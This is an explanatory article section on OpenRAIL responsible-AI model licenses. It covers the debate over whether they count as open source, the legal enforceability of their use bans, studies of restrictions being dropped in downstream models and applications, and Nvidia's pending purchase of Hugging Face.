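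### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It promised that the Hub would remain open to models from every developer, and its announcement does not mention licenses. Reuters reported that the US Justice Department has since been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (described in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). As of 4 December the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies hoped to close it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

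The purchase has had no visible effect on OpenRAIL so far. A new owner could change which tags the Hub offers or stop promoting the licenses, but it could not rewrite the terms on other people's models. Nvidia says it is the largest contributor of open models to the Hub, and it prefers a license it wrote itself, which the August study counted as permissive.

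## Disputes over openness and enforcement, 2023 to 2026

Critics of OpenRAIL mainly complained that the licenses restrict too much to count as open and that nobody can enforce the restrictions. The second complaint weakens the first, because a restriction that nobody can enforce takes away little freedom. But they can both be true if careful companies obey the restrictions and harassers ignore them.

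### Open but not open source

The drafters never called OpenRAIL licenses open source. In its FAQ, the RAIL Initiative states in capital letters that they are not, because the Open Source Definition does not allow restrictions on fields of use. It still calls them "open" because anyone can reuse, adapt and sell the model outside the banned uses.

While the Open Source Initiative was working on a definition of open-source AI, it put McDuff, Contractor and Jenny Lee, who had all helped write the 2020 paper on use restrictions, on a panel with Luis Villa. The summary in the Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* records an argument that nobody should dilute the term "open source", and that models with use restrictions need another name, such as "responsible source". A new name would not change anyone's rights, but it might stop people from assuming that an OpenRAIL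 model comes with the same freedoms as Linux.

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It keeps the four freedoms of free software: to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and share modified versions. OpenRAIL's use restrictions conflict with the first. Most models under Apache 2.0 or MIT don't meet the definition either, as McDuff and colleagues pointed out in 2025, because it also requires source code and, where possible, training data. Models released with unrestricted weights and little else count only as "open weights".

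A model can therefore be open in one respect and closed in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places BLOOM one step below "fully open", because its weights, data and code are available but its license restricts use. It places DeepSeek's R1 a step lower, among models that offer only weights, although R1's MIT license allows any use. BLOOM is the better choice for a researcher who wants to know what went into a model, but a company that wants to build a medical product would be better off with R1.

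The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, objects to the licenses themselves as well as their name. In April 2026 its licensing and compliance manager wrote that RAILs are nonfree and unethical, in a post that Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length. The foundation argues that RAILs don't require developers to release the training data, settings and source code that people need to control their own computing, so a company can attach a list of good intentions to a model and still keep its users dependent. It also argues that banning certain uses stops people from using the program for the common good.

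The complaint about missing data and code applies equally to Apache 2.0 and MIT, which the foundation accepts as free software licenses. The complaint that the license blocks good uses is more specific to OpenRAIL, and BLOOM's license supports it, since a literal reading stops an asylum seeker's lawyer from using the model to translate. The foundation would prefer strong copyleft licenses, with the copyrights held by organizations that can afford to enforce them, but this approach depends on copyright at least as much as OpenRAIL does.

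Others cared less about the definition. In *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, published on the Open Source Initiative's own site, Alek Tarkowski of Open Future asked whether the open movement should revise its definitions and accept responsible licensing as a "flavor of open". Tarkowski did not think it mattered most whether RAIL was really an open license. According to McDuff and colleagues, PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation, goes further and prefers very open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage".

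Whether a license counts as open source has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act excuses developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source license that allows access, use, modification and distribution. Models that pose a systemic risk do not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. This rules out the OPT-175B and Llama licenses. OpenRAIL has neither kind of limit, but it prohibits some uses, so it is less clear whether it qualifies. A developer who wants to rely on the exemption would be safer with Apache 2.0.

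### Who can sue whom

In the earlier example, Lab A releases a model under OpenRAIL-M, Firm B fine-tunes it and sells access through a website, and Customer C uses the website. Suppose C uses it to harass someone.

B has the clearest claim against C, because C accepted B's terms and B had to include the bans in them. B can sue or, much more cheaply, close C's account. But C is a paying customer, so B may prefer not to check whether C is violating the bans.

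A would have more trouble suing C. Kate Downing, a lawyer who writes about open-source licensing, objected in July 2023 that no contract links a model's owner to the customers of a company further down the chain. OpenRAIL-M defines "You" broadly enough to include C, but the license cannot bind C if C never agreed to it. C may not need A's permission under copyright law either, because the weights stay on B's servers and C never copies them.

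A's strongest claim is against B, which copied the weights under A's license. If B left the bans out of its terms, A could sue for breach of contract, or for infringement if copyright covers the weights. If A had gated the model, it could more easily prove that B accepted the license. If B included the bans but ignored C's behavior, A's case would be much weaker because, as Mitchell observed, the license may not require B to enforce them.

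The victim's right to enforce the license is also uncertain. Mitchell compared the question to the Software Freedom Conservancy's lawsuit against the television manufacturer Vizio. The nonprofit had bought Vizio televisions containing GPL software that it had not written. It argued that buyers could enforce the GPL's promise of source code because the promise was meant to benefit them. Mitchell did not know whether a person harassed through an OpenRAIL model could make the same argument. Sonar's lawyer suggested that the drafters copy the Cryptographic Autonomy License, which provides for enforcement by third parties.

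Even winning a lawsuit might not be worth much. Mitchell noted that lawyers want money, and that an individual wrongdoer may have nothing to offer except a court-ordered promise to stop.

### Whether a court would uphold the bans

All these claims assume that A owns something, which Sonar's lawyer doubted. Developers make some creative choices when they set up training, but the result is numbers that no human can read, so a model may be closer to data than to a creative work. If sued for violating a model's RAIL, the lawyer would first argue that nobody needs a license to use the model. As of August 2026, there was still no settled precedent on copyright in weights, and protection looked unlikely, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

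If weights have no copyright, Apache 2.0 and the GPL would have the same problem as OpenRAIL when developers apply them to weights. The problem would be more serious for OpenRAIL, because its purpose is to restrict what people do with a model once they have it. A developer who chose Apache 2.0 asked for little beyond notices and attribution, and so would lose little.

A could fall back on contract law, but that may not work in the United States. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that courts would enforce many of the terms that AI developers impose on users. One obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims that would in effect create a private copyright. The paper's 2024 version argues that preemption can apply even to material that copyright does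 not protect, such as facts, and suggests that machine-written text may be another example. If courts treated weights similarly, A could lose its copyright claim because copyright does not protect the weights, and then lose its contract claim because the contract would in effect give them that protection.

Henderson and Lemley mostly welcome this outcome. They argue that such terms discourage good-faith research, limit competition and create something like copyright ownership where none should exist. They admit that developers would have even fewer ways to prevent misuse, but they want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are bad. A license can be ready sooner than a law, as the RAIL Initiative's founders argued, but this helps only if the license is binding.

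Downing raised two further problems, vagueness and copyright misuse. She thought some of the bans were so vague that courts would probably refuse to enforce them. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replied that contract law has no rule that voids license terms for being vague. Courts strike down vague criminal laws because people have to obey them whether or not they agree to them, but when a contract is unclear, a judge normally works out what it means, often with a dictionary. In rare cases the terms are so unclear that a court finds there was never an agreement, which leaves the user with no license.

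Mitchell also looked at how companies respond to vague terms. The JSON license's "Good, not Evil" rule may be the vaguest license term ever written, yet IBM repeatedly asked for a waiver, according to the license's author, Douglas Crockford. Mitchell argued that vague terms keep cautious companies well within the limits, because finding out exactly where the limits are costs money. This is a good answer to the claim that vague bans have no effect, but such bans may still be unfair, because they may also deter companies with harmless uses in mind.

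People accused of infringement under US law can raise copyright misuse as a defense. A court can refuse to enforce a copyright if the owner has used it to control things that copyright does not cover, and a critic could argue that a license regulating medical advice does this. Downing mentioned the risk but assumed for the rest of her post that courts would not throw out the bans on either ground, an assumption Mitchell considered safe.

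### The drafters' replies

The RAIL Initiative had expected some of this when it introduced OpenRAIL-M. In its announcement post, it left enforcement to the licensor's discretion and argued that the bans deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because "there is always an enforcement potential". It also warned licensors that the bans alone might not be enough once a model was public.

Sonar's lawyer argued that the ban on medical advice will probably have some deterrent effect, because hospitals, medical device makers and national health systems have large compliance teams. The ban on harassment will probably have none, because serial harassers don't read license agreements. The lawyer suggested that the drafters treat these as two separate problems and leave criminals to the criminal law. A rule requiring openness about how people use a model might help regulators more than a list of bans.

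According to Sonar's lawyer, a large company with enough money and access to the source code could also avoid the license by training the model again from scratch, because it is unclear how the license on the old version would bind the new one. The license on a big open-source program is much harder to avoid this way, because nobody can easily rewrite the work of thousands of contributors.

Muñoz Ferrandis gave a different defense in May 2023, describing licenses as social institutions that set norms most people follow without thinking about a lawsuit. Developers who choose the GPL expect others to share their improvements, and the community broadly understands this. He hoped that OpenRAIL's restrictions would become familiar in the same way. Because each distributor must pass the restrictions on, each can also enforce them, which he called "decentralized control".

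The GPL comparison is only partly helpful. People who use GPL software can often see that a company has failed to publish its source code, and they have a reason to complain because they want the code. But the person who built a language model usually can't see that a bank is using it to make automated decisions. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) makes the more modest claim that RAILs can express ethical commitments but need other forms of accountability and oversight.

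### Whether the terms survive

If the restrictions had become a norm, people who build on a restricted model would usually keep them. Several research teams have checked large numbers of license labels, but none of their main figures covers OpenRAIL alone.

On the Hub, most models built from another model keep its license label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* examined 320,065 links between a model and another built from it, and found a different license in 14.98% of them. Some of those changes were legitimate, since OpenRAIL allows relicensing. But most of the changes were toward looser licenses, which led the researchers to suggest that a preference for openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

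*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 908,449 models on the Hub and used automatic rules to flag problems. About 13.2% had lost restrictive terms from an ancestor model. Adapters, small files of extra weights that users load on top of an existing model, were worse documented, and 56.67% omitted the license. Hobbyists often publish image styles as adapters, so this probably affects Stable Diffusion's descendants. The flags only indicate a risk, and the researchers do not present them as legal findings.

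The losses look far greater when models go into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models from the Hub. They confirmed that the programs ran the models and did not just mention them in a comment. They classed 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a program as license violations. Among programs that used models under AI-specific licenses, which include OpenRAIL and Llama's terms, only 0.4% had an AI-specific license themselves.

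*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. Applications kept a model's AI-specific license 4.2% of the time, and most of those that dropped it had a permissive license instead. StarCoder, BigCode's OpenRAIL-licensed model, appeared in 321 applications with a known license, and 314 of them had dropped its license type. The rise from 0.4% in the earlier study to 4.2% doesn't show that compliance improved, because the later study covered only models whose developers had declared their training data.

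These figures probably overstate how often people break the license. OpenRAIL does not require an application's own code to be under OpenRAIL, so a developer can release the code under MIT and put the bans in the terms of service. If the program downloads StarCoder from the Hub when it runs, the developer may not be distributing the model, and the user gets it from BigCode under the original terms. The count also depends heavily on the rules researchers apply. Jewitt and colleagues found violations in only 3.2% of the same links when they used the compatibility rules behind the European Union's licensing tool, which was not designed for AI licenses.

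Still, the license labels on those 314 applications give no sign of StarCoder's restrictions. Flow-down was meant to ensure that downstream users knew about the bans, which can have little effect as a norm on people who have never heard of them.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found at least one license conflict in 52% of the supply chains it examined for software built on language models. Only 0.89% of the conflicts between models and their base models were between a model with no license and one under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. But that license is mainly used for image generators, so a study of language models would miss most of its users.

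### Enforcement in practice

No lawsuit or takedown based on an OpenRAIL license is publicly known as of December 2026. In 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* observed that AI companies had not tried to enforce their use restrictions, and in 2025 McDuff and colleagues wrote that courts had not tested such clauses. Some disputes may have ended privately, since the RAIL Initiative treats court as the exception and advises licensors to start with a friendly message in case the other person made a mistake.

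Licensors also struggle to find violations. McDuff and colleagues, most of whom support RAILs, called the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Software companies already use scanners to find open-source code in their products. Similar tools could detect a restricted model such as StarCoder in a hospital's system, but not whether the hospital uses it to write billing software or to interpret test results. The researchers suggested a public place to report violations, fingerprints to identify a model's descendants, and watermarks to identify its output. Fingerprints and watermarks would help a licensor show where a model or text came from, though the licensor would still need evidence of what the user did with it.

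There has been more progress on the wording. The RAIL Initiative's license generator gives each license a unique identifier and a QR code, so that users can find the exact text. About half of the generator's users chose their own selection of bans. The RAIL Initiative had been working with the standards body IEEE since at least August 2022, and the resulting standard, IEEE 2840, was out by the time of the 2025 paper. McDuff and colleagues hoped the standard would make the licenses more consistent and their adoption easier to track, but neither it nor the generator can detect violations.

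For models on the Hub, a complaint to Hugging Face is probably the most practical remedy. The RAIL Initiative recommends one if someone publishes a derivative without the use restrictions and refuses to add them, and notes that third parties can also report such models. Because Hugging Face runs the platform, it can disable a model without settling who owns the weights or who agreed to the license.

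Removal stops new downloads from that page, but it does not affect copies people already have or stop a customer from misusing a model through a company's website. It also leaves the decision to a single platform, which is very different from the decentralized control Muñoz Ferrandis had in mind.
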